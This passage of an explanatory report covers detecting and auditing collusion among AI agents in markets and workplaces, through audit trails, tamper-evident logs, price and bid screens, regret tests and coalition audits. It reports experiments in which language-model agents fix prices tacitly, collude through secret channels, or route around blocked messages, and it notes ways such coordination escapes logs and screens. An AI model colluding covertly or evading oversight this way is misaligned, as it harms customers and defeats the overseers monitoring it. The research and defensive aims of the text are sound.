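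The CAT links the stages of an order through a chain of identifiers. Suppose a customer asks broker A to sell 1,000 shares, and broker A reports the order as A17. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which reports it as B902. Broker B then sends it to an exchange, which reports it as X5. Each firm also reports where the order came from or went next. FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, uses these reports to join A17, B902 and X5 under one identifier. If X5 is canceled, an investigator can trace it back to the customer's instruction.

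A different identifier, the CAT Customer ID, links the order to a customer. The broker converts the customer's tax number into a code, and the CAT converts that code into the ID. The same tax number always gives the same ID, so one person's accounts at two brokers share an ID even though the tax number never enters the database. If accounts 1 and 2 in the earlier layering example had one registered owner, an investigator could see that immediately. The ID wouldn't connect the accounts if account 2 were in a relative's name.

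Large traders also have to register with the SEC and give their registration number to every broker they use. This applies to anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month. A marketplace could set a similar threshold for agents, so that a small shop with one agent wouldn't have to register.

The CAT is slow by the standards of automated trading. Regulators receive the final links between an order's records on the fifth day after the trade. In 2025, the SEC conditionally excused the exchanges from producing provisional links the next day, to save money. A five-day delay is acceptable for an investigation that will take years, but an overseer who wants to stop agents during an attack needs records within seconds.

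The CAT is also expensive. In 2016, the SEC estimated that it would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) attributes the increase largely to growth in trading. The original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Savings have since cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

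Cloud computing for those 154 trillion events cost $135 million, or about 88 cents per million events. A marketplace for agents would have far fewer events, but each could take much more space. An order has a few dozen fields, while an agent's inputs can run to hundreds of pages.

### Privacy and funding disputes

Critics of the CAT object that a database of every investor's orders invites theft and government surveillance. In response, the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' tax numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020. In January 2026, it ended the reporting of customers' names and addresses and required the exchanges to delete those they already had. A regulator who finds a suspicious customer ID now has to ask the brokers whose it is.

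This has not satisfied the American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) reports that after a leak of SEC case files, the association argued that personal data remained at risk. Some critics want the CAT to drop retail investors' identifiers as well. That would further protect investors' privacy but remove the simplest way to recognize one person behind several accounts.

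The exchanges and brokers have also fought over who should pay. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding plan, mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers. The SEC approved a two-year replacement in March 2026. According to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, this plan divides the cost evenly among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association and others challenged it in court the same month.

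On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT itself and paying for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or a company it chooses. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the association welcomed the plan and that its president called the existing system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The exchanges still run the CAT, and the public can comment on the proposal until January 25, 2027.

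According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the proposal would also require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two clocks that meet this standard can still differ by 100 milliseconds, and trading programs can react faster than that. Timestamps alone therefore can't always establish which of two firms acted first.

### Identifying an agent and its operator

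The CAT relies on brokers to know who their customers are. Somebody has to create a similar link between AI agents and their users. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, discusses identifiers that would let people and companies know which agent they are dealing with. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, adapts the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent would carry three digital credentials: one for the user, one for itself, and one for what the user has authorized it to do. The glove marketplace could then reject any price change from an agent that lacked a wholesaler's authorization.

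Standards for such identifiers are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents, control what they may do and log their actions. In August, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure needed for safe deployment.

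Because operators can easily copy, modify and restart agents, even a standard identifier can mislead an overseer. Suppose wholesaler B starts a new copy of its agent every morning, so that about 120 copies set its prices over four months. If each copy has a new identifier and nothing connects them, no agent in the record responds to a rival twice, and a pattern of punishing rivals' price cuts is hard to find. If all 120 share one identifier, the marketplace may not notice that B rewrote the agent's instructions in the third month.

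The marketplace can avoid both problems by giving each copy its own number and recording which earlier copy it continues, what changed and which operator runs it. It can check for changes with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash, so comparing hashes of an agent's instructions and saved memory would reveal B's edit. It wouldn't show whether the edit mattered, because correcting a typo and ordering the agent to match its rivals both produce a new hash.

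Hashes also do little to identify a model that runs on its developer's servers. The operator usually can't inspect the model's parameters, so it has to trust the version number the developer gives. And if B runs 50 copies under one set of credentials, the marketplace may mistake them for a single agent.

The operator may not be the only party responsible, because other companies often supply the model, the tools or the software that connects them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that separate safety checks on each component can't assign responsibility for harm that comes from their combination. They propose a record of *provenance* that links every component to the party that built or maintains it. An investigator could then estimate that party's causal contribution as

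Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had the party's contribution been absent or neutral).

If the probability of harm was 60% with a company's pricing tool and would have been 10% without it, the tool's contribution is the difference, 0.5. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe this difference directly, so investigators would have to approximate it from logs and reruns. The record should also include what each party knew, or should have known, at the time. If the toolmaker had warned wholesaler B that the tool tended to follow rivals' prices, the date of that warning could matter as much as any price in the log.

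### Making the record tamper-evident

Someone with access to an ordinary log can edit it, and investigators of the July 2026 incident had to deal with falsified and missing records. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a log in which tampering leaves evidence. Its method for dividing responsibility depends on this log.

The log uses hashes and *digital signatures*. An agent creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check that the signature matches the agent and the message. In a warehouse where a planning agent directs a cart and a robot arm, the process would work like this:

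1. The planner tells the cart to take a crate to the arm. Its message contains the planner's name, the instruction, the hashes of any earlier messages it is acting on, and the effect it commits to, such as a crate at station 4.
2. The planner signs the message with its secret key.
3. The cart delivers the crate and sends the arm a signed message of its own. This message cites the planner's by including its hash.
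4. A recorder adds both messages to the log, with receipts for their delivery.
5. At the end of a fixed period, the recorder hashes every message, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. It signs this last hash, called the *Merkle root*, and links it to the hash of the previous period's records.
6. The warehouse operator, the robot's manufacturer, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same root.

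If someone later changes a word of the planner's instruction, its hash changes, and the new root no longer matches everyone else's copy of the root. Forging a message from the planner requires the planner's key. If someone deletes the planner's message, the cart's message still cites it, so an auditor can tell that it is missing. Citations also help to order events without clocks, because the cart's message contains the hash of the planner's message and so must have come after it.

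Du and Chen tested the log in a simulated facility. When they added forged messages to the signed log, Audita's findings didn't change, as expected, because Audita excludes anything that fails the checks. When they added the same forgeries to a copy without signatures or seals, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials, which shows how easily forgeries can mislead an analysis of ordinary logs. In a separate test, Audita flagged every deletion from the signed log.

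### What a sealed log can miss

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, including that nobody steals a signing key. A thief could use the key to send messages that appear to come from its owner. Even a genuine signature only identifies the sender, so an agent can still sign a message it knows is false.

Another assumption is that investigators can rerun the system exactly, with the same model, software and random choices. Audita needs exact reruns to test causes, but models on a developer's servers often don't allow them. Without them, investigators can still rerun an episode many times and estimate how often the outcome changes, though they can't be certain of reproducing the original run.

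The most important assumption is that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. Du and Chen tested what happens when this is false by moving 31% of the coordination outside that channel. The audit missed an average of 0.157 of the responsibility, on their scale from 0 to 1. Audita didn't assign too much responsibility to any agent, but it missed part of what the guilty agents had done.

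Tacit collusion would be a more serious problem, because the glove agents would send no messages for Audita to record. Du and Chen state that their log can't capture influence through a shared environment. The marketplace could reduce this gap by treating its price display as part of the recorded channel and logging which prices each agent looked up and when. The log would still miss any prices an agent got from another website.

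Citations have a similar weakness because they list only the messages an agent claims to have acted on, so the agent can hide a rival's influence by leaving the rival's message out. Delivery receipts help by showing which messages the agent received, including any it didn't cite but might have acted on.

### Records split between operators

Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations accept common rules, and open environments, such as the public internet, which have no central authority. The glove marketplace has common rules, but its records are still scattered.

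| Who holds records | What they probably have | What they probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Each wholesaler | Its own agent's instructions, inputs and reasoning | The other agents' records |
| The marketplace | Every price change and sale | What the agents read or sent elsewhere |
| The model's developer, if it hosts the model | Recent inputs and outputs of all three agents | Evidence that the agents sell in the same market |
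| An outside messaging service | Any messages the agents sent through it | The resulting prices |

The developer may have the most complete view, because all three agents use its model. But it may delete the data quickly or have promised its customers not to examine it, and it would see much less if the wholesalers used different models.

Pooling these records would let an overseer match messages, inputs and price changes across all three agents. But the records contain costs, stock levels and customers' orders, which the wholesalers have good reason to keep from competitors. Sharing them could even make collusion easier, since an agent that can read its rivals' costs and plans has less need to guess how they will react. So only the overseer, or an independent company working for it, should be able to read the pooled records. Restricting access would still not resolve the objection critics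 make to the CAT, that a single database is an attractive target for thieves.

The wholesalers could instead keep their own logs and give the marketplace only the Merkle roots. In a dispute, the marketplace could ask for particular messages and check them against the roots. A wholesaler could prove that one message belongs to a log of a million by disclosing that message and about 20 hashes, while keeping the other messages private. It would need to add a random number to each message before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival could hash every plausible price until it found a match.

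This arrangement protects confidentiality well, but it makes collusion harder to discover. A root contains no usable information about prices, so the marketplace would not know which messages to request unless it already had a reason for suspicion. A wholesaler could also keep a false log from the start, although the false entries might conflict with the other parties' records.

The best compromise is probably to pool a small amount of information about every action and seal the rest. For each action, the marketplace would collect the agent's identifier, its operator, the time, what it did and the price, while the wholesalers kept the agent's inputs and reasoning in sealed logs. The CAT has moved toward a similar division by pooling the orders and leaving customers' names with the brokers. The glove marketplace would first look for signs of collusion in the prices, and open the sealed logs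 only if it found some.

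## Screening outcomes for signs of joint action

An overseer can measure prices, bids and profits even when agents hide their messages or never send any. For over a century, US law has dealt with price-fixing mainly by banning secret deals between sellers. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), this approach fails with pricing algorithms because it relies on finding explicit collusion.

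Competition authorities already run *screens*, statistical tests that search large amounts of data for cases worth investigating. Most screens look for patterns that are common in cartels and rare in competitive markets.

### Price and bid screens

Cartels tend to keep prices steady even when costs change, because every price change requires a new agreement and members may mistake a cut for cheating. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2006) measured this effect in sales of frozen perch to the US military. After a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices rose by more than 200%. The researchers then looked for clusters of unusually steady prices among gas stations in Louisville, Kentucky, and found none.

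Bids contain more information than prices because the losing bids are also on record. When builders rig a tender, they choose the winner in advance and the others submit *cover bids*, which are meant to lose. Cover bids are often close together and well above the winning bid. The table compares two invented tenders for resurfacing a road.

| | Competitive tender | Rigged tender |
|---|---|---|
| Bids, in thousands of dollars | 100, 102, 107, 111, 118 | 100, 105, 105.5, 106, 106.5 |
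| Standard deviation of all bids, as a share of the average | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 2 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Gap divided by that standard deviation | 0.3 | 7.7 |

The winning bid is the same in both tenders, so a screen that used only the winning price would miss the difference.

Cartels also have to share the work, and in *bid rotation* members do this by taking turns to win. If four equally competitive builders bid for 12 contracts, the chance that none of them wins twice in a row is about 4%. A run like that is worth investigating, although a builder that has just won a contract may also be too busy to bid low for the next one.

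A *structural break* is a date when the usual relationship between a price and its causes changes. Suppose that for two years, each 10-cent rise in wholesalers' costs raised the price of gloves by about 10 cents, but over the next four months, costs rose by 50 cents and the price rose by $4. The marketplace can estimate when the relationship changed and compare that date with the dates of other events, such as the week the last wholesaler started using an agent. If it tests every possible date, it will often find an apparent break by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold than for a date chosen in advance.

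Machine-learning classifiers can combine several screens. In *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, Huber and Imhof (2019) trained classifiers on Swiss construction tenders that investigators had already identified as rigged or competitive. The classifiers correctly labeled more than 80% of tenders not used in training, with different error rates for the two kinds. That accuracy is useful for choosing which tenders to investigate but far too low to establish that a tender was rigged. If 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and a classifier correctly labels 80% of each kind, it flags 40 rigged tenders and 190 competitive ones.

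Screens have led to real cases. In *Screening for Bid Rigging*, Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2018) analyzed Swiss road-building tenders without any prior evidence of collusion. They combined several screens to isolate a group of firms that seemed to exchange cover bids and take turns winning. The Swiss competition authority opened an investigation based on this analysis and penalized the firms in 2016.

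A cartel that knows about a screen can try to evade it, for instance by spreading out its cover bids. This takes human conspirators some planning, but an AI agent could do it with almost no effort. AI agents could also trigger the screens without coordinating, since copies of one model may set similar prices.

### Trading algorithms

Experiments show that AI agents can produce outcomes of this kind by themselves. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two speculators know an asset's true value. Each wants to buy when the asset is cheap, but their purchases raise the price they both pay. Their combined profit would be highest if both traded cautiously, yet each could earn more in the short run by trading aggressively while the other holds back.

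A learning algorithm controlled each speculator. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each possible trade in each situation. It usually chose the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another, and it updated the table after every trade. The algorithms couldn't exchange messages, and the only history they had was the previous period's price and value. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and waited in each until both strategies had stayed the same for a million periods in a row.

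They measured collusion as

(profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading by others, the average was about 0.75. The speculators' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, though, which implies that even a perfect cartel would have gained only about 13%. An overseer of a real market, who doesn't know the competitive level exactly, could easily miss a difference of 10%.

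The speculators' reactions were easier to distinguish from competition. Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with an unexpected order and recorded the algorithms' responses. On average, the algorithms did not react to an order equal to about 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all provoked a similar burst of aggressive trading, which reduced both speculators' profits and mostly faded after one period. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the algorithms' inputs, the excess profit disappeared, so the threat of punishment had been sustaining it.

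When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms also made excess profits, but they didn't react to the disturbances. An aggressive trade sometimes loses heavily through bad luck. The algorithm then gives that trade a low estimate and stops making it, so the estimate is never corrected. An estimate that is too high after a lucky trade does get corrected, because the algorithm keeps making that trade. Both algorithms therefore end up too cautious, which happens to be profitable when both do it.

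Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and still count it as collusion, but it isn't tacit collusion in the usual sense because neither speculator is responding to the other. An overseer who saw only the profits couldn't distinguish it from tacit collusion.

The same economists have since studied algorithms that plan ahead, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Their simulated market includes investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The planning algorithms learned to buy together, push the price above the asset's value and then sell together to these investors. This scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion because each speculator has an incentive to abandon it once the price is far too high, and a speculator who didn't cooperate is difficult to punish if no large bubble forms. The algorithms still sustained the scheme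 without communicating. A surge in price followed by a reversal is among the EU's indicators of manipulation, so existing surveillance might detect this scheme sooner than it would detect cautious trading.

Goldstein, one of the three economists, argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent. Goldstein also considers these experiments more credible than those with human subjects, because an algorithm doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory. This reasoning is good when applied to simple learning algorithms, but a language model may recognize that it is being tested. The simulated market could also differ from a real one in ways that matter. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, and no firm would let an algorithm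 lose money for that long.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this long training because they can already reason about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two of them in charge of competing firms. In each period, each agent set a price and then learned both prices and its own sales. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that its competitor was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

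The agents quickly reached prices and profits well above the competitive level. The exact wording of their instructions strongly affected the results. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have earned. An overseer who read the first version would probably see nothing wrong with it.

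Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war was keeping prices high. They returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. The prices also fitted a pattern of reward and punishment, in which a low price from one agent led the other to set low prices for several periods, with the reaction gradually weakening.

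The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a more capable model than those in the original experiments. The pattern also held when demand fluctuated randomly and when different pricing algorithms competed, and the agents behaved similarly in auctions. The findings are becoming more relevant to real markets because several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

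### An auction with a chat channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether communication increases collusion. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In some sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, though nobody suggested using the messages to collude.

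Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with messages and ten without. They also tested two kinds of pressure in sessions with messages. One was an overseer agent that read the messages and could restrict them. The other was a note in which the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't keep their profit margins healthy.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
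|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and threat from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and threat | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk asked for more than $90, and their asking prices grew more alike over the session. A screen for low variance could have detected this. A screen for high profits would have missed it, because the sellers' high prices lost them many trades. Judging by the averages, they made little more than half as many trades as the silent sellers. The effect of messages on the trade price is also uncertain, since the margins of error for $90.52 and $87.71 overlap. The threat had a much clearer effect, and adding oversight barely reduced that effect.

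A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a smaller auction with three buyers, three sellers and a chat channel. A language model rated each game out of 10 for anticompetitive conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The ratings reflect the agents' messages as well as their trades, so they don't measure how much prices rose. Some sellers proposed taking turns to win, a practice called bid rotation that authorities look for in human cartels.

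Blocking messages between sellers didn't end the collusion in that auction, because some sellers colluded with buyers instead. One seller repeatedly agreed with a buyer to ask for $40 while the buyer bid $64, which guaranteed them a trade at $52 ahead of their rivals. A screen for high asking prices would miss this arrangement, but a screen for traders who repeatedly match with the same partner might find it.

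### Regret tests

A high price alone doesn't show whether a seller is colluding or just facing strong demand. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the data a pricing algorithm collects. The test calculates the seller's *regret*, which is how much more the seller would have earned with a better choice of price if the other sellers' prices had stayed the same.

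In the earlier example of tacit collusion, each glove wholesaler earned $100 a day at the high price but could have earned $250 for a day by undercutting the others. The test is designed to leave out the price war that would follow, so the wholesaler's regret is at least $150 a day. In a competitive market, a seller that sets its price well has little to gain from changing it, so its regret is close to zero even if demand is strong and the price is high.

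Both kinds of excess profit in Dou and colleagues' simulations should produce regret, since either speculator could have earned more in the short run by trading aggressively. The test therefore doesn't require judging intent, but it also can't distinguish an algorithm that punishes rivals from one that is merely too cautious.

The simplest version of the test compares the seller's earnings with what it would have earned by charging the best single price every day. This version can miss collusion. Suppose gloves cost two wholesalers $8 a box and hospitals order 100 boxes a day. The cheaper wholesaler gets every order, and the two share the orders if their prices are equal. The two have settled into charging the same price as each other, but that price varies from day to day.

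| Price both charge | Share of days | Each earns that day | One would earn by charging a cent less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 25% | $200 | $399 |
| $10 | 25% | $100 | $199 |
| $9 | 50% | $50 | $99 |
| Average | | $100 | $199 |

Each wholesaler earns $100 a day on average and could not have earned more by charging the same price every day. Charging $11.99, for example, would win all the orders on the $12 days and none on the others, for an average of $99.75. The simple test finds no regret, although the average price is $2 above cost.

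Hartline and colleagues instead use *calibrated regret*, which measures regret separately for each price the seller charged. On the days when a wholesaler charged $12, it would have done better charging $11.99, and on the other days it would also have done better charging a cent less. Its calibrated regret is $99 a day, so it fails the test.

Any such test has to estimate what a seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. The original proposal requires algorithms to try every price occasionally so that the data support this estimate. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by assuming the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller can't pass just by avoiding prices that would provide evidence against it.

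Sellers can still cheat by exaggerating their costs. If a wholesaler says an $8 box of gloves cost it $11.98, sharing the market at $12 appears as profitable as undercutting. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest that regulators accept only costs that are reasonable for the industry. The glove marketplace could check suppliers' invoices.

### High prices from an algorithm that passes

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a seller can have almost no regret even in a market with very high prices. In their model, one seller adopts a learning algorithm that guarantees low regret in the long run. A second seller then chooses a pricing policy that does well against that algorithm. Prices end up close to a monopolist's, even if the second seller's policy ignores the first seller's prices.

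A simplified version uses the same two wholesalers, which each pay $8 a box for gloves, and all 100 daily orders go to the cheaper one. Each morning, wholesaler B randomly charges $12 or $9.90 with equal probability. Wholesaler A's algorithm learns that its best price is $11.99, which wins the orders on half of the days and earns an average of $199.50 a day. Charging $9.89 would win every order but earn only $189 a day. A therefore has no regret, including by the calibrated measure, and passes the test.

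B earns $95 a day, and hospitals pay almost $11 on average. B could earn more tomorrow by charging $11.98, but if it did so every day, A's algorithm would learn to undercut it and the price would fall. B is better off if it keeps setting its prices at random. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that such arrangements can be stable, in that neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm.

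B would fail a regret test, because with A's price held at $11.99, charging $11.98 would have earned B $398 a day. An overseer that tests every seller would notice this, while one that tests only sellers with learning algorithms might not. But it would be hard to accuse B of colluding, because B made no agreement or threat and never looked at A's prices.

### Testing a group rather than each agent

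Regret tests were designed for sellers who are supposed to compete, but in many workplaces agents are supposed to cooperate toward goals the operator can state. Colosseum, Nakamura and colleagues' auditing system, tests for collusion in cooperative tasks where agents schedule meetings, divide up software work or arrange patient transfers between hospitals. The agents talk for several rounds, and then each chooses an action. A formula scores the combined result, so an auditor can calculate the best score the agents could have achieved.

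It matters whether the auditor changes one agent's action at a time or several together. Suppose two agents packing goods in a warehouse are told to use large cartons. The group's result is worth 10 if both obey. If only one uses small cartons, the stacks become unstable and the value drops to 6. If both do, the stacks are stable but waste space, and the value is 7.

| | Agent 2 uses large cartons | Agent 2 uses small cartons |
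|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses large cartons | 10 | 6 |
| Agent 1 uses small cartons | 6 | 7 |

If the value is 7 and an auditor corrects only one agent, the value falls to 6, whichever agent it is. Each agent therefore seems to have made the best choice available, and checking them one at a time shows no loss. Correcting both restores the value to 10, which reveals a loss of 3.

For a group of agents *S*, the auditor can calculate this loss as

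max *F*(new choices for *S*, everyone else's actual choices) − *F*(actual choices),

where *F* is the value of the result and the maximum covers every combination of choices the group could have made. This is a *coalition counterfactual*.

Colosseum's measure of overall regret compares the actual result with the best possible one, so it would detect the loss of 3. Its measure of coalition regret calculates how much more of the group's reward each member could have earned by changing only its own action, then averages this across members. If the two packers split the value equally, their coalition regret is zero. Coalition regret is better suited to showing who benefits. Nakamura and colleagues subtract the coalition's average regret from that of the other agents and call the difference *coalition advantage*. A positive number means the coalition's members came closer than the rest to the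 best result they could have had individually.

### The secret-channel test

Nakamura and colleagues used these measures to test 19 models. In the control condition, all agents talked on one public channel. In the test condition, two of them also had a secret channel. Some pairs had only the ordinary cooperative instructions, while others were also told to maximize their own joint reward. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

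| Change from the control condition | Ordinary instructions | Told to favor the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage, of 19 | 11 | 15 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point, of 19 | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, even without being told to. The count of 11 models is weak support, and it includes any increase in advantage, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to score higher or lower, 11 or more would score higher about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more, the count with explicit instructions, is about 1%, so the effect of those instructions is much better established.

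The secret channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra communication from the effect of secrecy. In one pair with ordinary instructions, an agent told its partner which task it was taking so that they wouldn't duplicate work. Messages like this could improve the pair's results without any collusion.

Agents that discussed collusion didn't necessarily benefit from it. Across the 19 models, the correlation between collusion rating and coalition advantage was slightly negative, at −0.14 for pairs told to favor themselves and −0.24 for the others. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the "collusion on paper" mentioned earlier may occur because the agents coordinate badly or lack any action that would carry out the plan.

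The hospital experiments illustrate the second problem. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, but those made up only of hospital departments often failed because they controlled too little. In the software experiments, colluders who tried to persuade other agents by claiming authority or trading favors sometimes hurt their own results by converging on the same attractive task. In the worst case, their coalition regret rose to 2.77 times its level without persuasion.

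Successful collusion can also leave the group's overall result almost unchanged. Some hospital coalitions had instructions to benefit themselves without changing overall performance. When these coalitions included the supplies agent, overall regret stayed at the level of honest groups, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the best possible result. Coalitions with instructions to sabotage the group, at their own expense if necessary, raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. An overseer who monitored only the overall result could have detected the sabotage but not the self-serving collusion.

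Colosseum works best when the operator can write down the group's objective and every agent acts once. In longer tasks, a poor result may come from a decision made hours earlier, and changing that decision would change what every agent did afterward. Colosseum's auditors also know in advance which agents might form the coalition. An overseer of a real platform usually doesn't know this, and checking every pair among 20 agents would take 190 joint comparisons.

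## Finding the agents that acted together

Suppose the glove marketplace now hosts 1,200 agents, and a screen shows that prices have risen much faster than costs. The overseer knows something is wrong but not which agents are involved.

Market regulators often begin with ownership records, addresses and logins. When these are missing or false, an overseer can look for links in behavior instead. The overseer first chooses *traces*, the kinds of recorded behavior that might connect two agents. It then gives each pair of agents a *link score* for how closely their traces match, and draws a graph in which each agent is a point and a line joins each pair with a high score. Finally, it searches the graph for dense groups, whose members have unusually many lines between them.

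| Trace | Example of a link | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Two agents often change their prices in the same minute | Both check the market at 9:00 |
| Shared resources | Two agents use the same online file | The file is a public price list |
| Similar actions | Two agents make the same series of price changes | Both are copies of one model |
| Complementary trades | Two agents trade mostly with each other | Few others deal in that product |

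### Linking traders

In *Detecting Collusive Cliques in Futures Markets*, Wang, Zhou and Guan (2011) applied this procedure to 1,893,519 orders for copper, fuel oil and rubber on the Shanghai Futures Exchange, covering nine trading days in 2008. They added up each trader's orders in each minute, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative, then calculated the correlation between every two traders' totals. The table gives their worked example, without the minutes in which neither trader placed an order.

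| Minutes after 9:00 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Trader 2 | 3 | −2 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation here is about 0.96, where 1 is the maximum and 0 means no linear relationship. Wang and colleagues linked traders whose correlation exceeded 0.90 and kept the links that appeared on at least two days. Before comparing traders, they excluded those active in fewer than 15 separate minutes of a day, which removed about 90% of them.

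This produced 18 suspected groups, and the exchange's archives and surveillance experts confirmed 17 of them. In most groups, the members came from one family, company or neighborhood, and in some, one person controlled all the accounts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even a confirmed group may not have broken the law. The method's *precision*, the share of flagged groups that are real, is 17 out of 18, but its recall is unknown because nobody counted the groups it missed.

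Wang and colleagues linked only traders whose totals moved in the same direction, so their method would probably have missed the two accounts in the earlier layering example. One account placed sell orders while the other bought, which would tend to move their totals in opposite directions.

Trades between suspects can reveal a different kind of group. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for wash trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where people use anonymous digital wallets to bet on events. They first scored each wallet by how consistently it closed its positions. Honest market makers also close their positions consistently, so the researchers repeatedly replaced each score with a weighted average of the wallet's initial score and its trading partners' scores until the scores settled. With equal weights, a wallet that starts at 0.9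 would fall to 0.5 in the first round if its partners were at 0.1, but stay at 0.9 if they were also at 0.9.

The method flagged 14% of 1.26 million wallets and nearly 25% of all trading volume. These are estimates, because nobody knows for certain which trades were wash trades. But direct transfers between wallets and shared display names also pointed to large clusters, some with tens of thousands of wallets, that traded almost entirely among themselves. The method is practical at this scale because it follows only trades that happened, instead of comparing all roughly 790 billion possible pairs of wallets.

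### Linking social media accounts

Social media platforms look for *information operations*, in which a government or another organization runs many accounts that pose as independent people. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) studied 49 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had attributed to operations in six countries, and from ordinary users who discussed the same topics. It used five traces of coordination: reposting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same sequence of hashtags, writing similar text, and quickly reposting the same people.

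Earlier researchers looked for pairs of accounts with very high link scores. On this data, their thresholds gave average AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.61, hardly better than guessing. Luceri and colleagues instead linked accounts that matched on any of the five traces and scored each account's *centrality*, which is high when an account is linked to other well-connected accounts. This raised the AUROC to 0.84. A classifier trained on accounts known to be guilty or innocent reached 0.95, but an overseer who faces a new kind of agent may have no such examples.

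A high link score can also be meaningless, because very active accounts share many popular items by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for this by randomly reassigning items among accounts while approximately preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 out of 1. Random reassignment produced a similarity at least that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active one. An overseer of AI agents would need the same correction, since two agents that each use a popular tool a thousand times a day will look similar even if they aren't coordinating.

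Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations. The best version averaged an AUROC of about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for one Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. A detector that worked well on past operations may therefore fail on a new one.

### Networks of customer accounts

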